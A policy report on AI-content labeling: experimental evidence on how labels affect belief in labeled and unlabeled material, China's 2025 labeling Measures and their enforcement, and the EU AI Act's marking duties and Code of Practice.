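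Someone who puts a false caption on a real photograph of a different protest can therefore benefit from AI labels, because an accurate labeling system would not mark the image. The team suggests that viewers may believe it because they assume the platform labels all false content, or because the labels draw their attention to AI and away from older kinds of deception. In an experiment with more than 400 participants, reported by The Debrief, AI labels on science posts made misinformation seem more credible and correct information less credible.

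In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) found that labeling headlines as AI-generated did not significantly change ratings of unlabeled headlines or trust in news or journalists. In their two experiments, with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain, the label lowered ratings of the headlines that carried it, whether they were true or false and whether a person or an AI wrote them. In the first experiment, it lowered ratings by 2.7 percentage points, compared with 9.3 for a label saying "false".

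This conflicts with the other results less than it seems to. The table puts three experiments on the same scale from 0 to 1.

| Experiment | Change in labeled items | Change in unlabeled items |
|---|---|---|
| Pennycook and colleagues, fact-check notices on headlines | −0.032 | +0.011 |
| Altay and Gilardi, AI labels on headlines, second experiment | −0.022 | +0.008 (not significant) |
| Pawelczyk and colleagues, AI labels on images | −0.091 | +0.019 |

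Altay and Gilardi's margin of error runs from −0.008 to +0.022, so their data are compatible with an effect as large as the other two. Their second experiment could also have hidden an effect, because the researchers told everyone, including the control group, that any AI-generated headline would carry a label. The control group saw no labels, so they already had reason to think that every headline came from a person.

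All of these samples came from opt-in online panels. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports an experiment with a random sample of British adults, who also rated an article as less accurate when it had an AI label. The label had limited other effects.

The German figures allow a rough estimate of how partial labeling changes average belief in AI images. If platforms label a third of AI images, as in Indicator's 2025 audit, the drop in belief in labeled images outweighs the rise in belief in unlabeled ones, and the average falls by about 0.02 on the scale from 0 to 1. If they label one in seven, as Instagram did in March 2026, the two effects nearly cancel out.

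### When doubt spreads

Altay and Gilardi cite earlier work in which informing people about deepfakes made them more likely to think that any video was fake, including real ones. They also cite evidence that common tips for spotting misinformation can lower belief in true news.

Many people now suspect genuine pictures without any prompting. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same article with either a news agency photograph or a matching AI image. Some of the photographs carried a credit, and some of the AI images carried a label. Many participants thought the real photograph was synthetic, and labels did little to correct the mistakes. Among people who believed the image was AI-made, even when it was authentic, demand for the outlet's newsletter was about 10 percentage points lower, and ratings of the outlet's quality were lower by a similar amount. The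 belief may not have caused all of this gap, because people who already distrust an outlet may be more likely to suspect its pictures.

Displays that show a file's origin can themselves create doubt. According to *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, a 2023 study by Feng and colleagues of indicators like those of C2PA found that participants confused the credibility of the indicator with that of the picture. A viewer might likewise doubt a genuine photograph because its certificate has expired or been revoked.

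Doubt about an item's origin does not always weaken its influence. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 1,601 Americans in which messages labeled as AI-generated were as persuasive as the same messages without the label.

### The liar's dividend

Politicians can exploit this doubt by claiming that genuine evidence is fake. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested whether this works in five experiments with 15,287 Americans in 2021 and 2022. Participants learned of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians had made an offensive or embarrassing remark. Some then read an invented reply. In one version the politician said so much misinformation was circulating that nobody could know what was true, and in another the politician accused opponents of spreading lies.

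After a written report of the scandal, the first reply raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations compared with silence, and the second raised it by 0.21. In the first experiment, the share of participants who opposed the politician fell from about 44 percent to between 32 and 34 percent. Even supporters of the other party became more favorable to the politician.

Politicians had a harder time dismissing remarks that participants had watched on video. Citing general uncertainty did not significantly help them, and blaming opponents helped in one of two experiments, by 0.14 standard deviations. In that experiment, in November 2022, 8 percent of participants had never heard of deepfakes, down from 22 percent in February 2021.

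The politician's gain may not depend much on people believing the lie. In the experiment with the most direct question, the share of people who thought the politician had really made the remark fell from 44 percent to about 35 percent, but the earlier experiments, with vaguer questions, found no clear change. Claiming that the story was misinformation worked better than apologizing, but not significantly better than a plain denial. It is therefore unclear how much of the benefit is new and how much liars have always gained from denying things.

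Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, doubted that video was as safe as these results implied. They noted that the earlier participants were somewhat familiar with half of the videos they saw, and familiarity makes information seem truer. In early 2024 they showed 182 people in Germany, mostly students, real footage of one of two American state legislators slurring a speech. Participants then read either an apology or a false claim that the video was a deepfake.

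Politicians who falsely called a genuine video a deepfake scored 1.2 points higher for leadership on a seven-point scale than those who apologized. Participants who read the deepfake claim also rated the video almost a full point closer to "technically manipulated" than those who read the apology. But the apology admitted to being drunk at work, which would probably lower a leadership rating whatever people thought of the video. In the researchers' own analysis, doubts about the footage account for only 0.2 of the 1.2 points. The experiment had no group that saw no reply, so it cannot show how much the lie helped and how much the apology hurt.

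People can also dismiss real footage without a politician's encouragement, as many commenters did in 2026 with the genuine video of Alex Pretti's earlier encounter with federal agents. The experiments on politicians predate the video generators of 2025 and 2026, which gave viewers better reasons to believe a politician who says real footage is fake.

### Why the results point in opposite directions

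A general warning, or a politician's claim that fakes are everywhere, makes people think more of what they see is fake. It doesn't help them decide which items to doubt, so they doubt genuine material too. A label also reminds people that fakes exist, but it suggests that someone is checking for them and that the unlabeled items have passed the check.

Whether labels make unlabeled items more or less credible depends on how much they raise viewers' estimates of how common AI content is, and on how much of that content viewers think gets labeled. Suppose a viewer thinks that 20 percent of pictures are AI-generated, and a warning raises that estimate to 40 percent. The viewer should then doubt every picture twice as much. If labels cause the same rise but the viewer believes that the platform labels three-quarters of AI pictures, the viewer should put the chance that an unlabeled picture is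 AI-generated at only 14 percent. If the viewer believes that the platform labels half, the chance is 25 percent, so unlabeled pictures look more suspect than they did before the labels.

The experiments only partly test this account. Altay and Gilardi labeled either all or half of the AI headlines, and neither choice had a significant effect on the unlabeled headlines. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, people judged posts with real photographs about equally well whether all the labels were correct or a third of those photographs wrongly carried an AI label. That comparison doesn't separate the unlabeled real photographs from the mislabeled ones. Pennycook and colleagues and Pawelczyk and colleagues also labeled at least half of the false or AI-made items. Platforms often label far fewer, and viewers who learn this may stop being reassured by a missing label.

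A label's wording changes how people treat labeled items, which may affect how differently they treat unlabeled ones. In Altay and Gilardi's second experiment, the AI label had no significant effect when the researchers explained that a journalist wrote the article and AI only polished it. Without an explanation, people assumed that AI had done everything. Pawelczyk and colleagues found no difference between the labels "AI-generated" and "Misleading", but they cite an American experiment in which "Manipulated" lowered belief about twice as much as "AI-generated".

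People's prior beliefs also affect their judgment. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment with Airbnb host profiles, all written by people. Telling participants that AI had written a profile lowered their trust only if they thought they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles. Prior trust in the platform probably has a similar influence, but the evidence is thin. Participants in *That's another doom I haven't thought about* were suspicious of the labels. In the group that saw only correct labels, 67 percent said they had noticed unlabeled AI images, although there were none. The question may have prompted some of those answers. In the German experiment, the gain for unlabeled images did not differ noticeably by political group or internet skill.

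### Teaching people to distrust what has no label

Pennycook, Pawelczyk, Altay and their colleagues did not tell participants in their experiments to distrust unlabeled items. Altay and Gilardi came closest to telling participants to trust unlabeled items when they promised that every AI headline would have a label.

The closest test of default suspicion comes from a third group in Pennycook and colleagues' second experiment. These participants saw "FALSE" on three-quarters of the false headlines and "TRUE" on three-quarters of the true ones, and the researchers told them that unstamped headlines had not been checked. Only 16 percent thought that fact-checkers had verified the unstamped headlines, compared with 38 percent of those who saw only "FALSE" stamps. The implied truth effect slightly reversed. Participants were willing to share 26.9 percent of unstamped false headlines and about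 35 percent of unstamped true ones, compared with 29.8 percent and about 40 percent in the control group.

Each participant in this group saw four true and four false headlines without a stamp, the same even split as in the whole set, so a missing stamp was not evidence that a headline was false. People still became warier of the unstamped headlines, by at least as much for the true ones as for the false ones.

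Proponents of labeling genuine content can cite this as evidence that people will learn to be careful with unlabeled items without being told to. Critics can point out that the caution did not help participants tell true from false. Participants were cautious about accurate headlines that nobody had checked, much as people would be about a genuine photograph from a phone that cannot sign its images. The experiment measured willingness to share, not belief, so some participants may simply have preferred to share headlines that came with a guarantee.

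## Platforms that must label suspected AI content: China

In China, platforms decide whether unmarked posts need an AI warning. Since September 1, 2025, a social network that receives a file without an AI mark has had to consider whether the uploader says AI made it and whether its own systems have detected signs of AI. If neither points to AI, the network doesn't have to warn anyone.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, issued the rules in March 2025 with the industry and public security ministries and the broadcasting regulator. Their English title varies by translation. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, has a full translation titled *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025). Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, has another in *China‘s new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content*,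 along with the Chinese text and the regulator's answers to reporters. A compulsory standard, GB 45438-2025, sets the format of labels and took effect on the same day as the Measures.

### The rules behind the Measures

Chinese regulators had been building up to this since 2019, according to *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China*, a study from the Oxford China Policy Lab. Rules issued that year required a prominent label on inauthentic audio and video made with deep learning or virtual reality. The 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms added a duty for platforms, which must label any unlabeled synthetic material they discover before letting it circulate further. The 2022 rules on "deep synthesis", the regulators' term for AI generation and editing, extended labeling to text, images and virtual scenes. They also required every service to add hidden labels, and services that might confuse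 the public to add visible ones as well.

All of these rules remain in force. The 2025 Measures add detail, including graded notices for platforms to use when they are not sure whether content is AI-generated.

### What a generator must attach

Labeling starts with the "service provider". The Standardization Administration of China's standard, *Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025), defines a service provider as an organization or individual that uses AI to offer the public a content-generation service, including through a programming interface.

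Under the standard, a label on a picture must contain "AI" or its Chinese equivalent, plus a word for "generated" or "synthesized", in letters at least 5 percent as tall as the picture's shortest side (54 pixels on a 1,080 by 1,920 image). A video must show the label at the start for at least two seconds. Audio can carry a spoken notice or the Morse code rhythm for "AI" (short-long, short-short). For text, a superscript "AI" is enough.

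Only services that might confuse the public must add visible labels. But the standard's typical examples include image, video and music generators, as well as any other service that generates or significantly alters content, so few consumer products could confidently claim to be exempt.

The hidden label is a line of text in the file's metadata, in a field whose name must include "AIGC" (AI-generated content), according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*. The label records whether the content is, may be or is suspected to be AI-generated, who produced it, which platform distributed it, and a reference number from each. Two spare fields can hold security data, such as a hash.

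The metadata mark can be much weaker than a C2PA record, which its maker must sign, because companies may leave the mark's security fields empty. Anyone with a metadata editor can add an unprotected mark to a genuine photograph to make it look AI-generated. But the mark doesn't require a certificate, so small developers who struggle to obtain a trusted C2PA signature can comply at almost no cost.

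CAC deliberately chose a less demanding method than watermarking. Yu Yonghe, who heads its network technology bureau, explained why in a February 2026 article that Geopolitechs translated in *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* (2026). Watermarks are more robust, but many small and medium-sized websites lack the skills to use them, so the Measures only encourage them. To save storage and processing, the mark records only the last platform that distributed the file, so an investigator cannot use it to trace a rumor back through every site that carried it.

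The regulators also left out hidden marks inside text, which they considered technically difficult or costly. A passage copied from a chatbot into a post also has no file metadata, so once someone deletes the visible notice, the platform can judge only the writing itself.

### How a platform decides

Article 6 of the Measures sets out three checks, which apply in order. Each leads to a different notice, and the platform records the result in the file's metadata using the standard's codes.

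| What the platform finds | What it must tell viewers | Code in the metadata |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata that identify the file as AI-generated | The content is AI-generated | 1 |
| No mark, but the uploader declares AI use | The content may be AI-generated | 2 |
| No mark or declaration, but a visible label or other traces of AI | The content is suspected to be AI-generated | 3 |
| None of these | Nothing | None |

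Only the third row involves suspicion, and it requires evidence, such as a generator's visible label on a picture whose metadata has been removed, or a detector's result. A missing mark only sends the file to the next check.

Platforms add a notice to all content that uploaders declare as AI-generated, but they add one to undeclared AI content only if they detect it. A detector that catches 80 percent of AI content would therefore leave one in five undeclared AI uploads without a notice. Declaring is worthwhile only if the platform punishes concealment, and the Measures leave most of that punishment to the platforms' own user agreements.

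A false detection can also affect later posts of the same file. When a detector mistakes a genuine photograph for AI output, the platform must record the suspicion in the file's metadata, where it can remain if someone downloads that copy and posts it elsewhere. Article 6 doesn't specify what the second platform should do. Its first check covers metadata that clearly identify AI content, and its second covers files with no mark, but a file marked "suspected" fits neither. A cautious platform would probably repeat the notice.

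Accounts differ on whether platforms must search for traces. *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* describes detection as a duty. Yu writes that the system does not require detection, because of limits on what platforms can do, and relies on users' declarations and the traces platforms identify. The wording of Article 6 supports Yu, since the third notice applies when a platform "detects" something. But CAC has taken action over unlabeled AI content on platforms, so a large company that chose not to look for traces would be taking a risk.

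The rules also set no acceptable error rate for detectors, though the standard does specify the height of the letters in a label. The regulator's guidance on detection is optional and vague. The Measures give creators no procedure for contesting a notice. Article 10 forbids harming other people's lawful interests through improper labeling, but it is unclear whether that covers unintentional detection errors.

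### Unlabeled output on request

Article 9 lets a provider supply content without a visible label to a user who asks for it, such as a designer preparing a picture for a client. The provider's user agreement must first make clear that the user is responsible for labeling, and the provider must keep a log of the recipients. The metadata mark must stay, and CAC told reporters that the user must declare and label the content before publishing it.

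This exemption works only if the metadata survive or the user is honest. Otherwise the platform is back to looking for traces.

Article 10 bans maliciously deleting, altering, forging or concealing labels, and bans supplying tools or services for doing so. The Measures have no penalties of their own, so agencies punish violations under other laws. App stores must ask developers whether their apps generate AI content and, if so, check their labeling materials.

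### Ten months of practice

The Oxford study, which follows the system for nearly ten months after it took effect, found that companies label their output in ways that suit their business. ByteDance, for example, takes a different approach in each of three products. Dramart, a tool for making short AI dramas, directs users to a watermark-free option and explains the legal requirements there. Dreamina, an image and video generator known in China as Jimeng, puts a visible watermark on free users' output and sells watermark-free output to subscribers. The overseas version of the video generator Seedance 2.0 adds no watermark by default, and people in China can reach it through a VPN.

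The Measures neither require nor forbid charging for clean output. But a paid option makes the label a nuisance that customers pay to remove, and users can also remove it without buying that option. Free programs on GitHub and paid services on the shopping site Taobao strip visible labels. Some AI companies offer watermark-removal features that work on their own labels, and some generators provide a clean file if the user downloads it by a different method.

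Unlabeled AI videos kept circulating after CAC first pressed platforms to act. In February 2026, a researcher from the newsletter ChinaTalk found many on Xiaohongshu (known in English as Rednote). In early June, during another campaign, the Oxford study's author still found obviously AI-generated videos without labels on Xiaohongshu and WeChat. These are individuals' observations, not samples, so they show that enforcement was incomplete but not how incomplete.

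The evidence on false positives is also anecdotal, and the study doesn't give an error rate for any Chinese platform. Users of Xiaohongshu and Weibo complained that platforms flagged posts they had written themselves, sometimes because they had followed a popular template. Digital artists whose work was flagged as possibly containing AI began livestreaming themselves at work to prove that they had made it. The practice became a recognized phenomenon, though artists can't use it for pictures they have already finished.

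The regulator's own figures are much larger. Yu writes that in the first four months, services such as Doubao and DeepSeek labeled more than 150 billion pieces of content, and platforms including Douyin, Bilibili, Xiaohongshu and Weibo added notices to more than 220 million, or about 1.8 million a day. The total combines notices that say "is", "may be" and "suspected", so it is impossible to tell how many there were of each, or how many were correct. In a survey by the secretariat of the committee that oversees the standards, 76.4 percent of respondents had noticed more labels after one month, and 60 percent thought they helped.

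Those notices are few compared with the number of uploads. Chinese internet users post more than 130 million videos a day. Even if every notice in Yu's tally had gone on a video, the platforms would have labeled the equivalent of about 1.4 percent of one day's uploads. A national campaign removed 960,000 problematic items in two months, or about one for every 8,000 videos uploaded, and not all of the items were unlabeled AI content.

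Xiaohongshu went further than the rules required. From January to April 2026 it handled more than one million cases of AI-related misconduct, of which over 800,000 were automated accounts and nearly 150,000 were fake posts made with AI. That is about 1,250 fake posts a day, on a network that receives more than 9 million posts a day. The company's motive was partly commercial, since users come to read about other people's experiences and automated accounts spoil that. A platform that earns money from traffic alone has less reason to look hard for AI misconduct, much as Wu and colleagues' model of disclosure predicts.

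### A day's notices on Xiaohongshu

Xiaohongshu gets 9 million posts a day, so a detector's errors there could affect many posts. Suppose that 10 percent of the posts are AI-generated and arrive unmarked and undeclared, and people made the rest. A detector that catches 80 percent of the AI posts and wrongly flags 2 percent of the others would put a "suspected" notice on 720,000 AI posts and 162,000 human-made ones. It would miss 180,000 AI posts.

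About 18 percent of the notices would be on human-made posts. Viewers would still learn something from the notices, because 80 percent of AI posts would carry one, compared with 2 percent of human-made posts. A post without a notice would have about a 2 percent chance of being AI-generated, down from 10 percent for posts overall.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. The table shows how it changes with less AI content, and then with the error rates that Yu, Zhang and colleagues measured on images that had circulated online.

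| Unmarked AI posts | AI posts caught | Human posts wrongly flagged | Correct notices a day | Wrong notices a day | Share of notices that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 2% | 720,000 | 162,000 | 18% |
| 2% | 80% | 2% | 144,000 | 176,400 | 55% |
| 10% | 60% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | 1.6% | 540,000 | 129,600 | 19% |
| 10% | 28% (average of ten classifiers) | 12% | 252,000 | 972,000 | 79% |

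With the detector in the first row, most notices are wrong when unmarked AI posts make up less than about 2.4 percent of the total. A successful labeling system would push a platform toward that point, because as more AI posts arrive with a mark or a declaration, fewer remain for the detector to find among the human-made ones.

Human reviewers could correct many of the mistakes, but if each of the 882,000 notices in the first example took one minute to check, the work would occupy about 1,840 people on eight-hour shifts every day. Xiaohongshu has said publicly that it has a very large review team.

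At a 2 percent error rate, a creator who publishes 50 posts would have a 64 percent chance of at least one wrong notice if the errors fell at random. The errors probably aren't random, since the complaints come mostly from people who write to templates or make digital art, so some creators would be flagged repeatedly and others never.

The notice itself only makes a creator somewhat less credible, but platforms add harsher penalties. Xiaohongshu restricts the distribution of unlabeled AI posts and may suspend or ban accounts for repeated or serious violations, so a human author there can lose their audience because of a detector error.

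### Enforcement in 2026

CAC's campaign against unlabeled content began in earnest in February. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration published batch of typical cases* (2026), on February 12 the regulator closed several investigations into platforms that had spread AI content without the required labels.

In late April CAC turned to generators. Reuters reported that it had ordered three ByteDance products, the apps Jianying and Maoxiang and the website Jimeng AI, to comply with the labeling rules, and had warned and penalized those responsible. TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI generated content* (2026) adds that the regulator cited the Cybersecurity Law and the 2023 rules on generative AI as well as the Measures. Jimeng sells watermark-free output, but CAC gave no details, so it isn't clear whether that was a reason for the penalty.

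Since July, the agencies have published much larger totals for a campaign against misuse of AI. By September 2, it had removed more than 5.61 million items and led to action against over 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). The campaign targeted false information, violent or vulgar material, impersonation and harm to children. CAC's Chinese notice, in Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026), lists seven kinds of example cases, none based on a missing label. They include accounts that used AI to rewrite classic novels as lurid dramas and others that faked disaster scenes. According to the notice, platforms also improved their detection models and expanded their libraries of faces, voices and known violations, and app stores retested apps already on sale.

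A case that CAC published on September 15 concerned labels more directly. *Key Takeaways from the CAC's Latest Enforcement Cases* (HexCode, 2026) describes a Sichuan company that ran a text and image generator inside WeChat. The company had not added visible labels or metadata marks, and files that users exported were also unlabeled. The regulator ordered the service offline. HexCode infers from this that missing labels can lead straight to removal, but the company had also skipped a compulsory security assessment, so the missing labels may not have been decisive.

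Some of the enforcement against unlabeled content has nothing to do with AI. Since May 2026, platforms have had to make sure that short videos with invented plots are labeled as fiction. TMTPost's *中央网信办从严处置一批短视频内容标注不规范的账号和平台* reported on July 10 that platforms had removed 241,000 videos and corrected or added labels 1.275 million times in about two months. Typical offenders used no AI. They posed as a single father delivering meals with a child in tow, or acted out a family quarrel. AI detectors would not help find these videos, and it would be wrong to label them as AI-generated.

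Police have also pursued a false claim that genuine content was AI-generated. Xinhua's *China highlights AI-related content in crackdown on online rumors targeting businesses* (2026) describes 14 cases of rumors about businesses that the public security ministry publicized in August. A man in Yangzhou had falsely claimed that a company's genuine video of a drifting car was AI-generated, and had also invented an accident involving a self-driving vehicle. Two other men had used AI to fake videos of car crashes. Most of the people in the 14 cases received administrative penalties, and one faced criminal charges.

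The labeling duties are still expanding. From September 1, 2026, every episode of an AI-made micro-drama, a very short serial, must carry a conspicuous notice, as the Hong Kong news agency 香港中通社 reported in *中國9月起施行新規* (2026).

### Models that people run themselves

The Measures apply to online services, but people can run open-weight models without using an online service. Article 2 defines the scope by reference to earlier regulations, including the Cyberspace Administration of China's *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022), the deep synthesis rules, which cover using the technology to provide internet information services within China. Someone who downloads an image model and runs it at home for private use does not provide such a service.

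Neither the Measures nor the standard mentions open-source models or their developers, so whether a company that only publishes weights counts as a provider is a matter of interpretation. The standard's definition depends on offering the public a generation service. Weights generate nothing until somebody runs them, so the more natural reading is that the labeling duties don't reach the company. The Oxford study treats developers of underlying models as "technology supporters", a separate category in the 2022 rules, and lists duties for them concerning security assessments, training data, and consent for tools that edit faces or voices.

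Many developers, including DeepSeek, both publish weights and run services. DeepSeek must label what its chatbot and programming interface produce. Another company that downloads the weights and builds a public app on them becomes a provider in its own right. CAC took a similar view of responsibility in one of its September cases, when it warned a Jiangsu company that only passed users' requests on to other companies' models. The offense was a missing security assessment rather than missing labels, but the company could not leave compliance to the models' developers.

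A person who runs the model at home has only one duty, under Article 10, which is to declare the output and use the platform's labeling function when they post it. If they do, viewers see that the content may be AI-generated. If they don't, the file usually has no label in its metadata, and whether viewers see a notice depends on whether the platform detects traces of AI generation. Rijsbosch and colleagues found no marks on the output of five popular open models, and detectors have trouble with modified versions of models, so someone determined to deceive has a fair chance of avoiding any notice.

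Deleting a marking step from open-source software probably doesn't break the tampering ban. The ban covers labels that the Measures require, and the Measures don't require a home user's software to add any. Maliciously removing a commercial service's label from its output is a clearer violation.

Unmarked files also come from sources other than open models. Videos from Seedance's overseas service return to Chinese platforms without a visible label, and foreign generators that attach C2PA records don't have to fill in the AIGC field. A platform that checked only that field would miss the C2PA record, but if it read the record, it could treat it as a trace of AI and attach the "suspected" notice.

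Developers of open image software could close part of the gap voluntarily. The AIGC field is a line of plain text, and a program could write it into every picture by default. However, the field includes an entry for the service provider's name or code, which doesn't fit a home user. The regulator could settle that with guidance, but Yu's list of planned work covers AI agents, digital humans, watermarking and the mutual recognition of marks between platforms, and does not include open-source developers.

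More recent policy may bring open-source models under the labeling rules. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the third version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September, extends oversight to these models. Oversight does not by itself create a duty to label output, however, and under the standard's current definition that duty still applies only once someone offers a service to the public.

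## Developers who must mark their output: the European Union

In China, a platform that receives an unmarked file must consider other signs of AI before deciding whether to warn viewers. The European Union leaves most platforms out of that decision. Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, instead puts duties on the people who make and use generators.

### Who marks and who labels

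Article 50(2) applies to providers, which the Act defines as people or organizations that develop an AI system, or have one developed, and put it on the market or into service under their own name, whether or not they charge for it. A provider whose system generates audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-generated. The marking must be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable (able to work across different companies' systems), but only as far as is "technically feasible", given the type of content, the cost and the state of the art.

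Article 50(4) applies to deployers, which the Act defines as people and organizations that use an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional activity. A deployer who makes a deep fake must disclose that AI made or altered it. The Act defines a deep fake as image, audio or video content made or altered by AI that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. The law firm Reed Smith (2026) reports that the European Commission, the EU's executive, reads "existing" broadly enough to cover a photorealistic portrait of an invented person.

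Deployers must also disclose when AI wrote text that they publish to inform people on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed the text and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it. Works that are evidently artistic, satirical or fictional need only a disclosure that does not spoil the work.

Both rules can apply to one picture. The company that runs the generator adds a machine-readable mark, and if the picture is a deep fake, an advertiser that publishes it adds a label for people.

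The Act excuses providers from marking output when a tool only assists with standard editing or does not substantially change the user's input. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems*, published on July 20, 2026, interpret these exceptions. They do not bind courts, but national authorities will use them as their main reference.

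According to Reed Smith, the final guidelines also exclude translations, source code, short outputs and messages between machines. Summaries and substantial rewrites still need a mark. A company can leave internal business output unmarked only if it does not intend the output to leave the organization, runs the system in a controlled environment and guards against foreseeable misuse.

A company that breaks Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized enterprises, the limit is the lower of the two figures under Article 99(6) of the Act, so a firm with a turnover of €400,000 can be fined at most €12,000.

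The rules took effect on August 2, 2026, and any generator launched since then must mark its output from the first day. An amendment to the Act, the AI Omnibus, gave providers of systems already on the market until December 2 to add marking, but gave deployers no extension for labels.

### Lawful files without a mark

Article 50 does not instruct viewers or platforms to doubt unmarked files. Under the guidelines, a platform that only spreads other people's content is not a deployer, and displaying a label does not make it one. The Commission encourages platforms to preserve marks. The largest platforms have separate duties concerning deep fakes under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms (Garina, 2026, *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*).

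Much AI content can also lawfully go unmarked, so an unmarked fake does not prove that anyone broke the law. Nobody has to go back and mark pictures, audio or video generated before August 2, 2026. Translations and very short texts need no mark, and neither does a picture that someone makes at home for private use with a downloaded model.

Article 50 does not require genuine photographs to be marked. Because the Act adds marks only to synthetic content, viewers have less reason to suspect that an unmarked file is synthetic, as calculated earlier.

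### Open-source systems and their components

Article 2(12) of the AI Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licenses from most of the law, unless they fall under Article 50. A volunteer project that gives away a complete image generator therefore has the same marking duty as a company that sells one.

The difference between a system and a component matters more than the exemption. Under Recital 97 of the Act, a model is not a system on its own and becomes part of one when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. The final guidelines apply this distinction to open-source releases. Reed Smith writes that software, data, models and tools that are not a complete AI system fall outside Article 50.

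Someone who publishes only weights therefore has no duty to mark. The Commission encourages but does not require makers of general-purpose models to build in marking, so that companies further down the chain can comply more easily. However, William Fry's *Part 1* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the May draft guidelines, says that for the most powerful models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, marking at the model level may form part of the risk reduction that the Act requires.

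The line between a model and a system is less clear in practice than in the guidelines. Weights often come with a script that loads them and a web page where visitors can try a prompt. The page looks like a system, but a script alone is harder to classify, so a cautious developer would add marking to it.

Being small does little to excuse a developer that offers a system from marking its output. Under the guidelines, technical feasibility does not depend on a provider's own resources, so a firm cannot call a method infeasible just because it has no staff to install it. According to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act — Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate* (2026), cost alone does not exempt a provider, though authorities may consider it when they judge what is proportionate.

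### From a lab's weights to a three-person firm

Suppose a lab publishes the weights of an image model. A hobbyist fine-tunes it to imitate old press photographs and uploads the new version. A three-person firm then builds a picture app on that version and sells subscriptions to advertising agencies.

| Who | Must mark output | Must label deep fakes |
|---|---|---|
| Lab that publishes only weights | No, but the Commission encourages it | Only those it publishes itself |
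| Lab that also runs a public demo | Yes, for the demo's output | Only those it publishes itself |
| Hobbyist who uploads fine-tuned weights | No | Yes, if they could influence public debate |
| Hobbyist who releases a complete free app | Yes | Yes, if they could influence public debate |
| Three-person firm | Yes | Only those it publishes itself |
| Advertising agency | No | Yes |
| Social network where the agency posts | No | No |

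A hobbyist who fine-tunes a model and shares the result is supplying a component. If they package the same model with an interface and offer it under their own name, they become a provider, even if the app is free.

The hobbyist may also have to label particular pictures. William Fry reports that the exception for personal activity is narrow under the draft guidelines. For example, it does not cover a deep fake of a local politician shared on social media to criticize the politician's decisions, because the deep fake could influence public debate. The invented protest picture from the start of this report would probably need a label for the same reason, although neither the person who made it nor the lab that published the model had to mark the file.

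The firm has the heaviest duties. It is responsible for the result even if it relies on the lab's watermark, which the hobbyist's fine-tuning may have weakened. Any test results the lab published would apply to the lab's own copy, so the firm has to test the version it uses or add a watermark on its own servers.

A firm that sends its model to customers' computers has less control over the model, because customers can alter it. For firms of any size, then, what is feasible depends on where the model runs.

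A lab or firm outside the EU has the same duties if its output is intended for use in the EU. The final guidelines say that incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorized use there should not by itself bring a provider under the Act. A foreign hobbyist whose free app a few Europeans happen to find may therefore have none of these duties.

### What the Code of Practice asks

The Act sets four qualities that providers must achieve but gives no method. *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), published on June 10, fills in the detail. Six independent experts wrote it after consulting 187 participants from industry, research, civil society and governments. Signing the Code is voluntary. Signatories must do what it introduces with "will" and can skip what it introduces with "encouraged" or "may".

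The section for providers starts from the premise that no single marking technique yet has all four qualities. Signatories therefore have to mark images, audio, video and formatted documents in two layers:

1. Signed metadata record that AI generated or altered the content, with a timestamp where the system can supply one.
2. An imperceptible watermark in the content itself survives if the metadata are lost.

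Plain text, such as a chatbot's reply, cannot carry metadata, so the watermark is enough. Texts shorter than 200 tokens, about 150 English words, need no watermark, because current methods cannot mark them with basic reliability. A provider may use a different method, or a single layer, if it can show the authorities that the result is at least as good.

The Code asks signatories to keep their signing keys secret except where the setting does not allow it, such as in software that runs on the user's own machine. The exception matters to open-source developers, who have no good place to hide a key. The Code also requires established standards for metadata but does not mention a trust list, so a small project could perhaps comply with an intact signature even if verifiers don't recognize the signer.

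Signatories must also offer a free tool that detects their marks, which can be a published specification, a program or an online service. If the public may see the content, the public must be able to use the tool, but a provider may limit its text watermark detector to verified experts because such detectors are less reliable. By February 2, 2027, signatories must make their detectors work together, for instance through a shared service or a public signal in the file that names the right detector. Until then, someone with an unmarked picture may have to try each company's tool in turn.

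Bontcheva and colleagues ask for watermarks and detectors that still work after cropping, compression, screenshots, paraphrasing, repeated translation, and printing and scanning, but they set no maximum error rate. Signatories test against their own benchmarks until the authorities recognize common ones, and two companies with very different detection rates could both report success.

Small firms get some relief. A signatory with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for very heavy use of a detector that is expensive to run, but it may never charge journalists, researchers, fact-checkers, civil society groups or regulators. Firms can scale their paperwork and staff training to their size. They can also use another company's watermark, detector and test results. A firm that relies on open-source tools has to document only what is not already public.

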